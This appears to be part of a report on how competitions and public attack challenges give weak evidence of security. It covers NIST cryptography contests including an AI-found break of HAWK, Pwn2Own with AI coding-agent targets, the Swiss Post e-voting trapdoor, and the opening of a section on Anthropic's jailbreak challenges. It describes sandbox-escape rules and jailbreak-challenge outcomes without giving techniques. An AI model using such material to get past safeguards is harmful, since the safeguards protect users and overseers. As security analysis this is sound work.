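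Few people can do cryptanalysis and are willing to publish it, and a competition gives them dozens of new designs to study. Bernstein doubts that the average entry gets more scrutiny per year than it would have had outside a competition. The organisers of the European competition eSTREAM included the stream cipher F-FCSR in their final portfolio, then removed it five months later because someone had broken it.

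He also offers a simple model. Let p(M) be the probability that someone publicly breaks a proposal within M months, and p(∞) the probability that someone ever does. If a competition picks at random from the entries that survive 36 months, the winner is breakable with probability

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)).

Suppose that out of 1,000 proposals, researchers break 100 in the first 36 months and another 10 over the next twelve years. The winner then has at least a 10/900 chance, or about 1.1%, of being breakable. Cryptographers normally worry about far smaller risks. These figures are invented, and Bernstein says someone would have to collect the real ones. SIKE would have easily passed the 36-month filter.

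Even so, competitions are probably the best method available. Bernstein can think of many more failures among algorithms that were not chosen by competition. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, the suspected backdoor that Marlinspike put into his parody protocol, which led NIST's advisory committee to recommend open competitions. The process also worked for SIKE in the way that matters most to users, because the break came before NIST had standardised it. The full method was public immediately, and anyone could run the code. However, NIST had promoted SIKE less than four weeks before the break, so the timing was partly luck.

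### AI cryptanalysis in 2026

NIST's competition for additional signature schemes produced a similar case in 2026, with an AI system as the attacker. HAWK, a lattice-based scheme first published in 2022, had passed two rounds of expert review. NIST advanced it to the third round in May 2026 but cautioned about its "relatively novel security assumptions" (quoted by participants in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026).

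In June, Anthropic sent HAWK's designers an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing costs. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates that the attack reduces the work of recovering a HAWK-512 key from 2^150 operations to 2^108, and a HAWK-1024 key from 2^288 to 2^182. Both computations remain far from feasible, but 2^108 is well below NIST's Level 1 target. The attack recovered a key from HAWK-256, a small version meant for practice, in a few hours on one server. Larger keys would have restored the lost security but removed the scheme's main advantage,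 its efficiency. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published.

Like the attack on SIKE, the attack on HAWK built on known results. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice could halve its bits of security. The model found such a symmetry. The cryptographer Matthew Green observes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and comes from applying known tools more thoroughly. He adds that too few people have analysed the hard problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

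Human experts were working on HAWK at the same time. In June 2026, Cong Ling and three colleagues published a much stronger attack that depended on several unproven assumptions. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes testing the attack over two days with help from AI models and finding that one assumption failed. Ling afterwards wrote to NIST's forum that "humans are slower than AI".

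Saarinen's slides also describe a cash challenge that did end unbroken. In 2023–24, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi ran a contest on small versions of McEliece, a cryptosystem from 1978, and labelled each by the work a brute-force attack would require. By the deadline in May 2024, nobody had solved an instance labelled above 83 bits. In 2026, Saarinen used an attack he had developed through AI experiments to solve five with higher labels, which would have earned him $50,000 two years earlier. The instance labelled 252 bits took about six minutes on a laptop, while the one labelled 129 took four and a half hours on a server, so the labels were a poor guide to difficulty. The attack works only on particular kinds of parameters and does not break the standardised version, Classic McEliece.

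These results weaken the case for trusting a system because human experts have spent years failing to break it. The number of years was always a rough measure of how much competent searching had been done, and 60 hours of machine work found something that two years of review had missed. Trust should fall most for young public-key schemes with a lot of mathematical structure. AES held up much better. For about the same money, Mythos sped up the best attack on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, but that attack is still wholly impractical and does not work on the full cipher.

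Lattice cryptography as a whole has also held up so far. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers by an internal model. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one describes new quantum attacks on the NIST standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA that are far beyond the capacity of any conceivable computer, and that the other three support the security of such systems.

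Older cryptography may be at greater risk. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses "have always existed", pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Since the companies want faster adoption of those standards, the flaws are probably in the public-key systems that the standards replace. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses but will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Outsiders therefore know that some widely used systems are weaker than the published research suggests, but cannot check how much weaker.

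## Time slots and missing entrants at Pwn2Own

NIST let anyone attack SIKE by any method for years, whereas Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that began in 2007, gives each entrant half an hour to break into popular software or devices live. Journalists often write that whatever nobody broke has "survived". Google's Chrome browser survived three contests in a row, from 2009 to 2011, but nobody attacked it in at least two of them.

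### How the contest works

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) organises Pwn2Own. It buys information about software flaws year-round and passes it to the vendors. ZDI was part of the network security business TippingPoint at the time of the Chrome contests and now belongs to the security company Trend Micro. A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, and an exploit is code that uses one or more flaws to take control of a system.

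Zero Day Initiative's rules for its May 2026 contest in Berlin gave a fixed list of targets with a prize for each. For example, a full break of Chrome was worth up to $175,000 and a break of the database Chroma $20,000. Contestants had to register for a particular target at least a week ahead. The targets ran the latest patched software in its default configuration.

ZDI draws the order of contestants at random. Each has 30 minutes to make up to three attempts of ten minutes each, and the first to succeed wins the full prize. To succeed, contestants must get past the target's built-in defences and run code of their choice. They must then give ZDI the exploit and a paper explaining every flaw it used. If ZDI or the vendor already knew about one of the flaws, ZDI may pay less.

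Contestants do the difficult work before the contest. Charlie Miller, who won four years running, said in 2011 that in every previous year his exploit had been "ready to go for months", according to TechCentral.ie's *iPhone, BlackBerry tumble to Pwn2Own hackers* (2011). When a French team broke Apple's Safari browser in five seconds that year, the five seconds covered only running the finished exploit, not finding the flaw.

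A failed attempt is equally hard to interpret, because an exploit has to work reliably during the slot to succeed. Suppose an exploit works one time in ten. If the three attempts in a slot are independent, all of them will fail about 73% of the time (0.9³). But a criminal who used the same exploit against 1,000 people could expect to break into about 100 of their computers.

### Four meanings of an untaken prize

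If nobody collects the full prize for a target, one of four things may have happened:

- Nobody registered to attack it. A completely insecure product would also survive a contest that nobody entered against it, so this outcome is hardly evidence of security at all.
- Someone registered but withdrew or stayed away. They may have failed to build a working exploit, but there are other reasons. Jon Oberheide signed up to attack an Android phone in 2011 and did not appear, because he had already told Google about the flaw, as iTnews' *iPhone and BlackBerry hacked in security contest* reported.
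- An attempt failed in the time allowed. This is some evidence that the target is hard to exploit reliably, though the flaw may be real.
- An attempt worked but used a flaw that the organiser or vendor already knew about, which ZDI calls a collision. The contestant gets less money, but the target is just as broken.

Press reports have often failed to distinguish these outcomes. In 2011 the only contestant registered to attack Firefox withdrew, and eWeek wrote that the browser "survived". InternetNews' *Chrome, Firefox Weather Pwn2own, iPhone Falls* (2011) went further and said that Chrome and Firefox had "defied the hackers' onslaught". No contestant broke into a smartphone in 2009, but Fortune's *Smartphones 1 hackers 0* (2009) pointed out that the organiser had mentioned only two attempts. Fortune added that a security firm had shown in a conference talk how to break into an iPhone.

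### Chrome from 2009 to 2013

| Year | Top prize | Who attacked Chrome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $5,000 | No known successful attempt; Miller had a flaw but could not exploit it | Unbroken |
| 2010 | $10,000 | Nobody | Unbroken |
| 2011 | $20,000 | Nobody; two entrants had registered | Unbroken |
| 2012 | $60,000 | The French firm VUPEN | Broken |
| 2013 | $100,000 | Two researchers from MWR Labs | Broken |

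Chrome was harder to attack than its rivals because it handled web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker therefore usually needed two flaws, one to take over the process and another to escape it. According to OSNews, Miller said in 2009 that he had found a flaw of the first kind but did not know how to exploit it. His remark is better evidence for Chrome's security than the contest result, because it describes what happened when a skilled attacker tried.

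The 2010 result added no evidence that Chrome was secure, because nobody had tried to attack it. The Next Web's *Google Chrome Remains The Unhackable Browser* (2010) acknowledged this in its first line. New Atlas' *The security myth exposed (again)* (2010) was more careful, noting that the surviving browser was not necessarily more secure than the others.

For 2011, Google offered $20,000 of its own money. On the first day, contestants could use only flaws in Chrome itself, even to escape its sandbox. On the second and third days, they could also use flaws in Windows, and Google and ZDI would split the prize. In the Chromium Blog's *Chromium to Feature in Pwn2Own Contest!* (2011), Google said it was not betting that Chrome couldn't be hacked, since all browsers have bugs, and that it would learn most from real exploits.

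Nobody attempted to attack Chrome at the contest. According to IT World Canada's *Google's Chrome untouched at Pwn2Own hack match*, one of the two registered entrants did not show up, and the other, "Team Anon", preferred to work on its attack on a BlackBerry phone. The same article reported that Chrome was about to set a record by surviving three consecutive contests.

Vincenzo Iozzo, Willem Pinckaers and Ralf-Philipp Weinmann broke into the BlackBerry through a flaw in WebKit, the software that both its browser and Chrome used to display web pages. The next day Google released a Chrome update that fixed the flaw, which it rated as high severity. *Stable and Beta Channel Updates* (Kersey, 2011) listed a reward of $1,337 for the three researchers. Softpedia (2011) quoted the contest's manager, Aaron Portnoy, as saying that the same team had signed up to attack Chrome and then withdrawn. They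 would still have needed a way out of Chrome's sandbox. But Chrome went unbroken even though it had a serious flaw that contestants knew about and used on another target that week.

Two months later VUPEN announced that it could reliably get past the sandbox and run code on users' machines, as The Register (2011) reported. VUPEN may not have been able to do this in March, but the three-year record was still a poor guide to what attackers could do by May.

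### Google's dispute with the organiser

Google planned to sponsor Pwn2Own again in 2012 but withdrew about a week before the contest. It explained in the Chromium Blog's *Pwnium* (2012) that contestants would no longer have to reveal their full exploits to vendors, or even all the flaws they had used. Google set up a rival contest, Pwnium, at the same conference, with $60,000 for each full exploit that used only flaws in Chrome, and up to $1 million in total. Winners had to give Google the full exploit and every flaw it used. The post also said that Chrome's record in past contests had a drawback, because "not receiving exploits means that it's harder to learn and improve".

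Portnoy disputed Google's account, telling Kerner in *Did Google Pwn Pwn2Own?* that vendors always received full details of the vulnerabilities found at the contest. ZDI also argued that even $60,000 would not draw out something as rare as a sandbox escape, according to CIO's *Google scrubs Pwnium hack contest*.

VUPEN used two vulnerabilities to compromise Chrome, the first browser to be broken at Pwn2Own that year. Google paid $120,000 for two Pwnium entries, and the Chrome Blog's *Pwnium* (2012) reported that Google had updated the browser within 24 hours of receiving each one. After two contests in which nobody tried to attack Chrome, three attacks on it succeeded in one week.

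Google was right about the practical effect of the disclosure rule. According to the public vulnerability record for VUPEN's escape, Vulners' *CVE-2012-1846*, the researcher had not identified which product contained the flaw. The evidence on price is mixed. Two people handed over complete exploits for $60,000 each, so ZDI was too pessimistic about them. But Andy Greenberg's Forbes article, reproduced by Information Security News, quotes VUPEN's chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, as saying that his firm would not share its technique with Google "for even $1 million" because it wanted to keep it for its customers.

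If Pwn2Own had required full disclosure in 2012, VUPEN would probably have stayed away. If the two Pwnium entrants had also been absent, Chrome might have gone unbroken for a fourth year while VUPEN held a working exploit that it was free to sell.

In 2013 ZDI began requiring contestants to hand over their exploits and the flaws they used, but contestants still broke Chrome again. The Chromium Blog (2013) reported that the winners used one flaw in Chrome and one in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. A disclosure requirement therefore doesn't always keep capable attackers away, at least if the prize is large enough. It is impossible to say how much of the change since 2011 came from larger prizes, because the rules also changed and researchers had more time to study the sandbox.

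### What the same exploit sells for

Contest prizes compete with a private market in which companies and government agencies buy exploits to use them. Miller won $5,000 for breaking Safari in 2009. He told an interviewer that another winner's exploit for Internet Explorer on Windows, which had earned the same prize, could easily have sold for $50,000, and that this was a low estimate. Softpedia's *Government agencies that want to snoop around pay 5 times Google's bounty* (2012) reported that government buyers paid at least five times what Google offered, which would be at least $300,000 for an exploit that earned a $60,000 prize.

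People who enter anyway must want something besides the money, or have an exploit that is worth less elsewhere. Miller said he liked showing what he could do and that the headlines helped his company. He also thought his Safari exploit was worth about a tenth as much as the one for Internet Explorer. VUPEN got publicity from Pwn2Own in 2012 while keeping the most valuable part of its attack.

A contest that offers the same prize for every browser, as in 2009, tends to attract exploits for the easier ones. An exploit for a popular, well-defended browser is rare and sells for more on the market, so its owner gives up the most money by accepting the prize. Chrome's survival is therefore weaker evidence of its security than it appeared to be, but it is still some evidence. A high market price is also a sign that a product is hard to break, and it could be more informative than an empty slot in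 the contest schedule.

An annual contest can also delay the repair of flaws. When Google replaced Pwnium with a year-round reward in 2015, Google engineer Tim Willis explained that someone who found a series of flaws good enough to win would probably wait for the next contest to report it. Until then, the flaws stay unfixed and other attackers may find them.

### AI targets in 2025 and 2026

Pwn2Own added an AI category in Berlin in 2025. In *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, Childs (2025) counted 28 zero-days at the event, seven of them from the AI category. The seven included flaws in the database Redis and in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets isolated programs use Nvidia's graphics chips. ZDI later wrote that the Nvidia targets had produced "wins, losses, and collisions".

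In 2026 the organiser expanded this to 13 targets, including three coding agents, AI systems that write and run code for a user. The rules for the agents exclude jailbreaks and other model outputs "that do not cross security boundaries". A contestant has to run code outside the limits that the agent's sandbox and permissions are supposed to enforce. Attacks that need the agent's unsafe modes or add-ons from other companies don't count either. The results therefore concern the software around the model, and an agent could survive every attempt even if its model could easily be prompted to produce harmful text.

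Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) describes what happened to each target. The results included all four kinds of untaken prize.

| Outcome | AI targets in Berlin, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nobody attempted it | Postgres pgvector, Llama.cpp, Nvidia Dynamo |
| Entrant withdrew | One entry against LM Studio |
| Attempt failed | The only attempt on Oracle Autonomous AI Database; one on OpenAI's Codex |
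| Flaw already known | Two of four entries against Anthropic's Claude Code; one against Codex; one of four against Nvidia's Megatron Bridge; one of the two flaws in an entry against Ollama |

Most of these targets were broken. Two other teams found flaws in LM Studio, several broke Codex, and both attempts on the coding agent Cursor were full wins. The Ollama entry worked but earned $28,000 instead of $40,000 because of the known flaw.

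Trend Micro attributes the collisions on Claude Code to flaws that had already come up during the contest, which would mean that these teams earned less because the random draw placed them later. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) instead reports that the flaws were already in ZDI's database. In both accounts the exploits worked on the current product, so counting only full wins would underestimate how often contestants broke it.

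The three targets that nobody attempted are harder to interpret than Chrome was in 2010, because the Berlin contest could not fit everyone who wanted to enter. Trend Micro says that it received a record number of submissions and had to be selective. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reports that some of the rejected researchers published their exploits themselves, including for Nvidia and AI products. A target with no attempts may therefore have had willing attackers who did not get a slot. More entrants also withdrew than the organiser expected, and it declined to speculate about why. One possible reason is that vendors update some products so often that an exploit that took weeks to develop can stop working just before the contest, a problem Trend Micro mentions in connection with Ollama.

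Oracle's database had the best result of any AI target attacked in Berlin. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 day one results* (2026) records that the contestant, Park Jae Min, could not get his exploit working "within the time allotted". Antipov's *Pwn2Own за один день взломал Galaxy S26, Codex, Oracle AI Database* (2026) reports that contestants broke Oracle AI Database five months later, on the first day of the next Pwn2Own in Ireland.

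## The Swiss Post e-voting intrusion test of 2019

For four weeks in 2019, anyone in the world could attack the internet voting system that Swiss Post planned to introduce, and nobody broke in. During the same weeks, cryptographers who read the system's source code found that someone who controlled one of its servers could change votes and still produce a mathematical proof that the count was correct. These results allow something close to a comparison that is not possible for Chrome in 2010, because nobody knows what the researchers who did not attack it would have found if they had studied it in some other way.

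### The test and its rewards

Swiss cantons have run trials of online voting since 2004. The Federal Chancellery authorises them for federal votes. Before a canton could offer online voting to its whole electorate, the system needed individual verifiability, which lets voters check that the system recorded their own vote correctly, and universal verifiability, which lets auditors check that the result matches the recorded votes. Swiss Post, the national postal service, had a new system, with software by Scytl, that was supposed to provide both. Federal law required certification and publication of the source code. In 2017 the federal government and the cantons added a public intrusion test, their name for a public attack challenge.

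The Bundeskanzlei's final report, *Vote électronique* (2019), describes how the test worked. It ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019, about as long as a real vote stays open. The federal government and the cantons contributed 250,000 Swiss francs (CHF), of which CHF 150,000 went to Swiss Post and CHF 100,000 to SCRT, a security company that registered the participants and assessed their reports. Swiss Post offered between CHF 100 and CHF 50,000 per report, up to a total of CHF 150,000. According to iTnews' *Swiss government invites public to find holes in e-voting system*, Swiss Post would pay at least CHF 30,000 for changing votes without voters or auditors noticing, CHF 20,000 if auditors would notice, and CHF 10,000 for breaking the secrecy of votes.

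The conditions were generous in several ways. The test system matched the one planned for real votes, except that Swiss Post had switched off a tool that blocks suspicious internet addresses. Participants could read the source code beforehand, were protected from prosecution if they kept to the rules, and could publish their findings after a waiting period.

By the end, 3,186 people from 137 countries had registered. Only 1,090 people or teams logged in, 822 people obtained voting cards, and 80 sent in 173 reports. SCRT confirmed 16 of these, all breaches of best practice such as an outdated version of a web framework. Swiss Post paid CHF 2,000 in total for the 16. Nobody broke into the infrastructure, manipulated a vote or breached voting secrecy.

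### What the rules left out

On the first day of the test, the Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzlei) published a fact sheet, *Öffentlicher Intrusionstest* (2019), giving its reasons for the main exclusions.

| Excluded | The Chancellery's reasons |
|---|---|
| Attacks on voters' devices | Attacking other people's devices is illegal. If one participant let another attack their device, the organisers could not tell a real attack from a staged one. |
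| Social engineering | Staff and voters would know about the test and be unusually alert, so the results would not reflect real conditions. |
| Denial of service | These attacks are well known and not specific to e-voting. They would disrupt the test, and a separate simulation is a better way to check the defences. In a real vote, people could still vote by post or in person. |
| Cantons and printers | The cantons prepare the data, print the voting papers and count the votes on guarded computers with no network connection. Checking the protections on site is more efficient than attacking from a distance. |

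Each of these exclusions is reasonable on its own, as are most exclusions in bug bounties. According to the same fact sheet, participants could still demonstrate attacks on devices, and defeating individual verifiability was part of the test.

The exclusions also left some combined attacks untested. Staatskanzlei Freiburg's *Anforderungen von Bund und Kantonen zu öffentlichen Intrusionstests* (2019), which sets out the binding requirements, also excluded any manipulation of votes that individual verifiability could detect. Individual verifiability detects manipulation only if voters carry out the check. An attacker might change someone's vote and send them a fake message telling them to skip the check, but the rules excluded both parts of this attack.

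SCRT's own report, quoted in PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 'minor' vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*, says that the scope for attacking votes on the server side was "very limited" because participants could not reach the back end directly. This limit does not appear on any list of exclusions. Participants would first have had to break in over the internet, whereas universal verifiability is meant to protect an election after a break-in or when an insider is dishonest.

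### How the system shuffles votes

The system has to count votes without revealing who cast them. Each voter's device encrypts the vote before sending it. Four servers then shuffle the encrypted votes before the authorities decrypt them, because the authorities could otherwise use the order of arrival to link each vote to a voter.

Each server takes the list of encrypted votes, puts them in a new order, and re-encrypts them so that they look different but still contain the same choices. It also removes part of the encryption. As long as one server keeps its order secret, nobody should be able to trace a vote through the whole process. But a dishonest server could swap some votes for others, so each server must prove, without revealing the order, that the votes it passed on are the ones it received.

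The proof uses a method by the cryptographers Stephanie Bayer and Jens Groth. In outline, it works like this:

1. The server commits to its new order. A commitment is like a sealed envelope, because it hides a value but should prevent the server from changing that value later.
2. The server receives a number x that it could not have predicted. The votes it received get the weights x, x², x³ and so on. It commits to the same weights, rearranged to match its new order.
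3. It proves that the weights in the envelope are the correct powers of x, in the order it committed to in step 1.
4. It proves that the outgoing votes, combined using the weights in the envelope, contain the same thing as the incoming votes combined using theirs.

If the server has swapped a vote, the two combinations in step 4 will almost certainly differ. The server could make them match by using different weights, but then it would fail step 3. The checks therefore catch a swapped vote only if the server has to use the same weights in both steps.

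### The trapdoor

Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, showed that a server could use different weights in the two steps. To commit to a number a, the server picks a random number r and publishes

H^r × G^a,

where H and G are two fixed public values. It later opens the commitment by revealing a and r. This is binding only if the server does not know how H and G are related. Suppose it knows that G = H^e. It can then open the same commitment as any other number b, by claiming that the random number was

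r′ = r + e(a − b).

The secret number e is called a trapdoor. For example, suppose e is 5, so G = H⁵. If the server commits to 2 using r = 3, it publishes H³ × G² = H¹³. But H⁸ × G¹ is also H¹³, so the server can claim that it committed to 1 using r = 8. The real system commits to many numbers at once and uses a separate G for each, but the same trick works.

In Swiss Post's code, each server generated these public values itself without proving how it had chosen them. It picked a random exponent and raised a known number to that power, so it computed the trapdoor every time. The security of the proof therefore depended on the server erasing the exponent afterwards, which no auditor could check.

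Lewis and her colleagues used a small election to show how a server could cheat. Suppose the first two votes are for Anna, the third is for Beat, and the fourth is for somebody else. The server replaces the second vote with a copy of the third, so Beat wins by two votes to one. In step 3 it opens the envelope honestly, as x, x², x³ and x⁴. In step 4 it opens the same envelope as x + x², 0, x³ and x⁴. The forged vote has zero weight, and Anna's remaining vote carries the weight of both originals, so the two combinations match and the auditors see a valid proof.

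For this attack, the server had to know the random numbers that voters' devices used to encrypt the votes it manipulated. It could get them if the devices were infected with malware or generated poor random numbers. The researchers also described a second attack, by the last server in the chain, that needed no information from voters' devices but worked only if the election represented its candidates in a particular way. They published false proofs that passed verification, and wrote that no change to the audit alone could have detected the manipulation. The servers also had to generate H and G in a way that ruled out a trapdoor, and auditors had to check this.

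Thomas Haines of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and Rolf Haenni of the Bern University of Applied Sciences found the same flaw independently. Lewis and her colleagues saw no evidence that anyone had planted it, and thought it consistent with a mistake by well-intentioned programmers who did not fully understand a complicated method. Scytl had a formal proof that its system was secure, but it assumed that the shuffle was sound.

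### A flaw in the system already in use

The final report lists three serious flaws that researchers found in the published documents and code. The first was the trapdoor. Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system* reported a second, also in universal verifiability, as the test was ending. The third affected individual verifiability and was also present in an older system that four cantons had been using in real votes since 2016.

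In both systems, voters receive a sheet by post with a secret code for each possible answer. After they vote, the website displays codes, which they compare with the sheet. If malware on a voter's device changes a yes to a no, the voter should see the wrong code.

The device sends the encrypted vote with a second piece of encrypted data, from which the servers work out the codes, and it must prove that the two match. To do this, it runs its claim through a hash function to produce a challenge it cannot control, then answers the challenge. In 2020, Haines, Lewis and colleagues explained in *How not to prove your election outcome* that Swiss Post's system left the encrypted vote out of the hash. A malicious device could therefore finish the proof first and then work out an encrypted "vote" to fit it. Voters would see the codes they expected, but their ballots would contain nonsense, and the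 count would reject them as invalid.

Swiss Post said that it would always have noticed invalid ballots when decrypting them, and that it could rule out any manipulation of past votes. The Federal Chancellery (2019) said more cautiously that it had no indication of manipulation. Officials who noticed an invalid ballot would still not have known from it how the voter had meant to vote.

Haines and colleagues found further problems and reported that one of the weaknesses was also in a system used for a state election in New South Wales, Australia. They did not know whether other countries were affected, because many of Scytl's customers do not publish their code.

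### Whether these findings counted

According to the final report, the three flaws fell outside the test because nobody had demonstrated them by attacking the system under test. iTnews had reported in advance that participants had to report flaws in the source code separately. The trapdoor would have let a dishonest server change votes without voters or auditors noticing, which was the kind of attack Swiss Post offered its largest reward for. Under the rules, however, the researchers could not receive a reward for finding the trapdoor, although PortSwigger wrote that they had chosen to forgo one.

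Some official statements did not clearly separate the intrusion test from outside study of the code. The Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw in Swiss Post's* (2019) credited the discovery to "testers" during the intrusion test, in conjunction with the code's release. Lewis, Pereira and Teague, who found the trapdoor, had not enrolled in the test and had downloaded the code from an unofficial copy. The official copy's non-disclosure agreement barred people from publishing a flaw until 45 days after their last contact with the owners about it. If the three had accepted those terms and reported the trapdoor on 12 March, the day their paper appeared, they could not have published it before 26 April, more than a month after the test ended.

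Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) gives figures for both kinds of scrutiny.

| | Intrusion test | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| Findings submitted | 173 | 84 |
| Findings accepted | 16 | 28 |
| Critical findings | 0 | 3 |

This was not a controlled experiment. The people who read the code included specialists in voting cryptography, whereas the testers, according to the final report, presumably included interested citizens as well as experts. The report also says that publicity about the test may have drawn more people to the code, in which case the test contributed indirectly to the discoveries.

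The scope explains only part of the difference. A participant could hardly have demonstrated the trapdoor, since that required control of a shuffling server. But demonstrating the flaw in individual verifiability required only a voting card and a modified program on the participant's own device. The Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* confirms that Swiss Post would have paid for an attack that broke individual verifiability without the voter noticing. A participant could therefore probably have demonstrated this flaw within the rules, but nobody did. Finding it required comparing the code with the theory of the proofs it implements, and participants were unlikely to discover it by attacking a website for four weeks.

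### "Ballot box not hacked"

Swiss Post announced the test result and the suspension of its system in the same headline. The electronic ballot box "could not be hacked", but the source code contained critical errors, so Swiss Post would not provide the system for the vote on 19 May. Both findings were true. The claim about the ballot box described what outsiders had managed to do over the internet in four weeks, while the errors in the source code affected whether anyone would notice if a server or a voter's device manipulated votes. The system failed badly on this second point and still passed the test, so passing was no evidence that verifiability worked.

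The press release also made the test sound more demanding than it was. It said that around 3,200 international IT experts had "inflicted targeted attacks" on the system, but that is roughly the number who registered, and about two-thirds of them never logged in. It added that attempts to overload the system had failed. The rules prohibited such attacks, so the failure of a few stray attempts is very little evidence of how strong the defences were.

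In *Error in the source code discovered and rectified*, Swiss Post played down the trapdoor. It said that the flaw did not in itself let anyone into the system, and that an attacker would have needed control of Swiss Post's secured infrastructure and help from several insiders with specialist knowledge to exploit it. This may well be right, since Swiss rules also require that nobody can reach critical data alone. That is a good reason to think an outsider could not have used the trapdoor to steal an election that spring.

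But universal verifiability is meant to guard against insiders. The law required it to work even if attackers controlled all but one of the server-side components. Telegram had given x7mz a similar answer, that it had always controlled its own server. In the Swiss case, the Chancellery, as regulator, did not accept the argument and concluded that the system did not comply with the law.

Swiss Post also disclosed that someone had identified the error in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. The system went through certification with the flaw still in it. The Federal Chancellery acknowledged in *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020) that the existing controls and certification had missed the flaws and were "not effective enough". Independent reviewers whom the Chancellery appointed in 2019 found more vulnerabilities in the older system, and Swiss Post withdrew it permanently in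 July 2019.

The Chancellery stated in its fact sheet on the first day of the test that an intrusion test cannot prove that e-voting is secure. It also said on its question-and-answer page that such a test does not aim to prove that e-voting cannot be hacked. The aim was to find and fix weaknesses and to let more independent experts get to know the system.

### Later tests and examinations

Swiss Post developed a new version and began publishing it in 2021, this time with a permanent bug bounty. Experts consulted by the Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzlei) in 2020 had warned that any non-disclosure agreement would "massively reduce" the number of qualified people reading the code. The Chancellery also began to commission its own examinations. Its ordinance (Federal Chancellery, 2022) requires independent bodies to examine the cryptographic protocol, the software, the security of the infrastructure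 and its operation, and the protection against intrusion. The law also requires a public intrusion test.

In *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System* (March 2022), Haines, Pereira and Teague found the new protocol much improved but wrote that "serious issues remain". They described several attacks, including one in which a dishonest component could impersonate an honest one because the software checked that a message carried a valid signature but not whose signature it was. Another attack broke the secrecy of votes because the servers did not have to prove that they knew their shares of the secret key. This attack was possible under the law's assumptions about which parties to trust but not under those in Swiss Post's specification, so a test that used the company's assumptions would have had no reason to count it.

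Swiss Post's *E-Voting der Post geht in nächste Entwicklungsphase* described the first round of expert reports as broadly favourable but accepted that they called for improvements and clearer documentation. That summer, Zubkov (2022) described five more vulnerabilities in an assessment at the Swiss university EPFL and reported four of them to Swiss Post.

The next public test took place from 8 August to 2 September 2022. SwissCommunity's *Swiss Post's e-voting system passes another test* (2022) reported about 3,400 participants and 60,000 attacks. According to IPC's *Hackers put e-voting system to the test* (2022), Swiss Post received two findings and confirmed one, a minor improvement unrelated to security, for which it paid CHF 500. A handful of experts reading documents had again found much more than thousands of people attacking from outside, although Swiss Post had changed the system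 since the March report, so the two results do not concern exactly the same version. In *Running the Race* (2022), the three examiners, Haines, Pereira and Teague, argued that their findings illustrated the value of mandatory examination, because Swiss Post could fix the problems before an election.

The Chancellery also hired SCRT to attack the web application with access to the source code. SCRT found that the firewall around the live system "drastically" reduced what an attacker could try, so it also attacked a copy without the firewall. SCRT could not affect the integrity or secrecy of any vote on the servers. This is better evidence than an unbroken public test because the attackers were professionals who could read the code and attack without the firewall in place. However, SCRT did not test the mathematics of the shuffle.

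In 2023 the government licensed four cantons to resume trials, and it later extended the licences to June 2027. The public tests continued too.

| Year | Participation, as reported | Reports | Confirmed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,186 people registered | 173 | 16, all "best practice" | CHF 2,000 |
| 2022 | About 3,400 participants | 2 | 1 low | CHF 500 |
| 2024 | 6,923 internet addresses | 4 | 1 low | CHF 4,500 |
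| 2026 | 5,479 internet addresses | 85 | 1 high, 1 medium, 4 low | About CHF 38,000 |

The participation figures don't reliably show how much effort went into the test. Swissinfo's *Hackers find only minor issues with Swiss Post's e-voting system* reported the 6,923 addresses of 2024 as "7,000 ethical hackers", but one person can use several addresses, and someone who opens the page once and leaves is also counted. Swiss Post's *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test July 2024* (2024) states that only 146 addresses, about 2% of the total, made more than 50 access attempts. By then the top reward, for manipulating votes without detection, had risen to CHF 250,000.

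In *Hacker test passed*, written for Swiss Post, Dauner (2026) reports that Swiss Post gave 20 selected testers extra means of examining the system in detail during the 2026 test, which ran from 6 to 24 July. The number of confirmed findings rose to six, compared with one each in 2022 and 2024. The deeper access may well explain the increase, but Dauner does not say who made each finding, and participation was also about twice as high as in 2025. The most serious flaw might have made the voting server unavailable, but it posed no threat to votes already cast. Swiss Post used the headline "Hacker test passed" because none of the six findings was critical.

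## Anthropic's jailbreak challenges, 2024–2026

Like Swiss Post's results, the results of Anthropic's challenges on its safeguard classifiers are hard to compare over time because the system and the testers' access kept changing. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an invited programme announced in August 2024, but in an open demonstration in February 2025, someone found one within a week. Anthropic then redesigned the system and reported in January 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of the new version.

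### How the classifiers work

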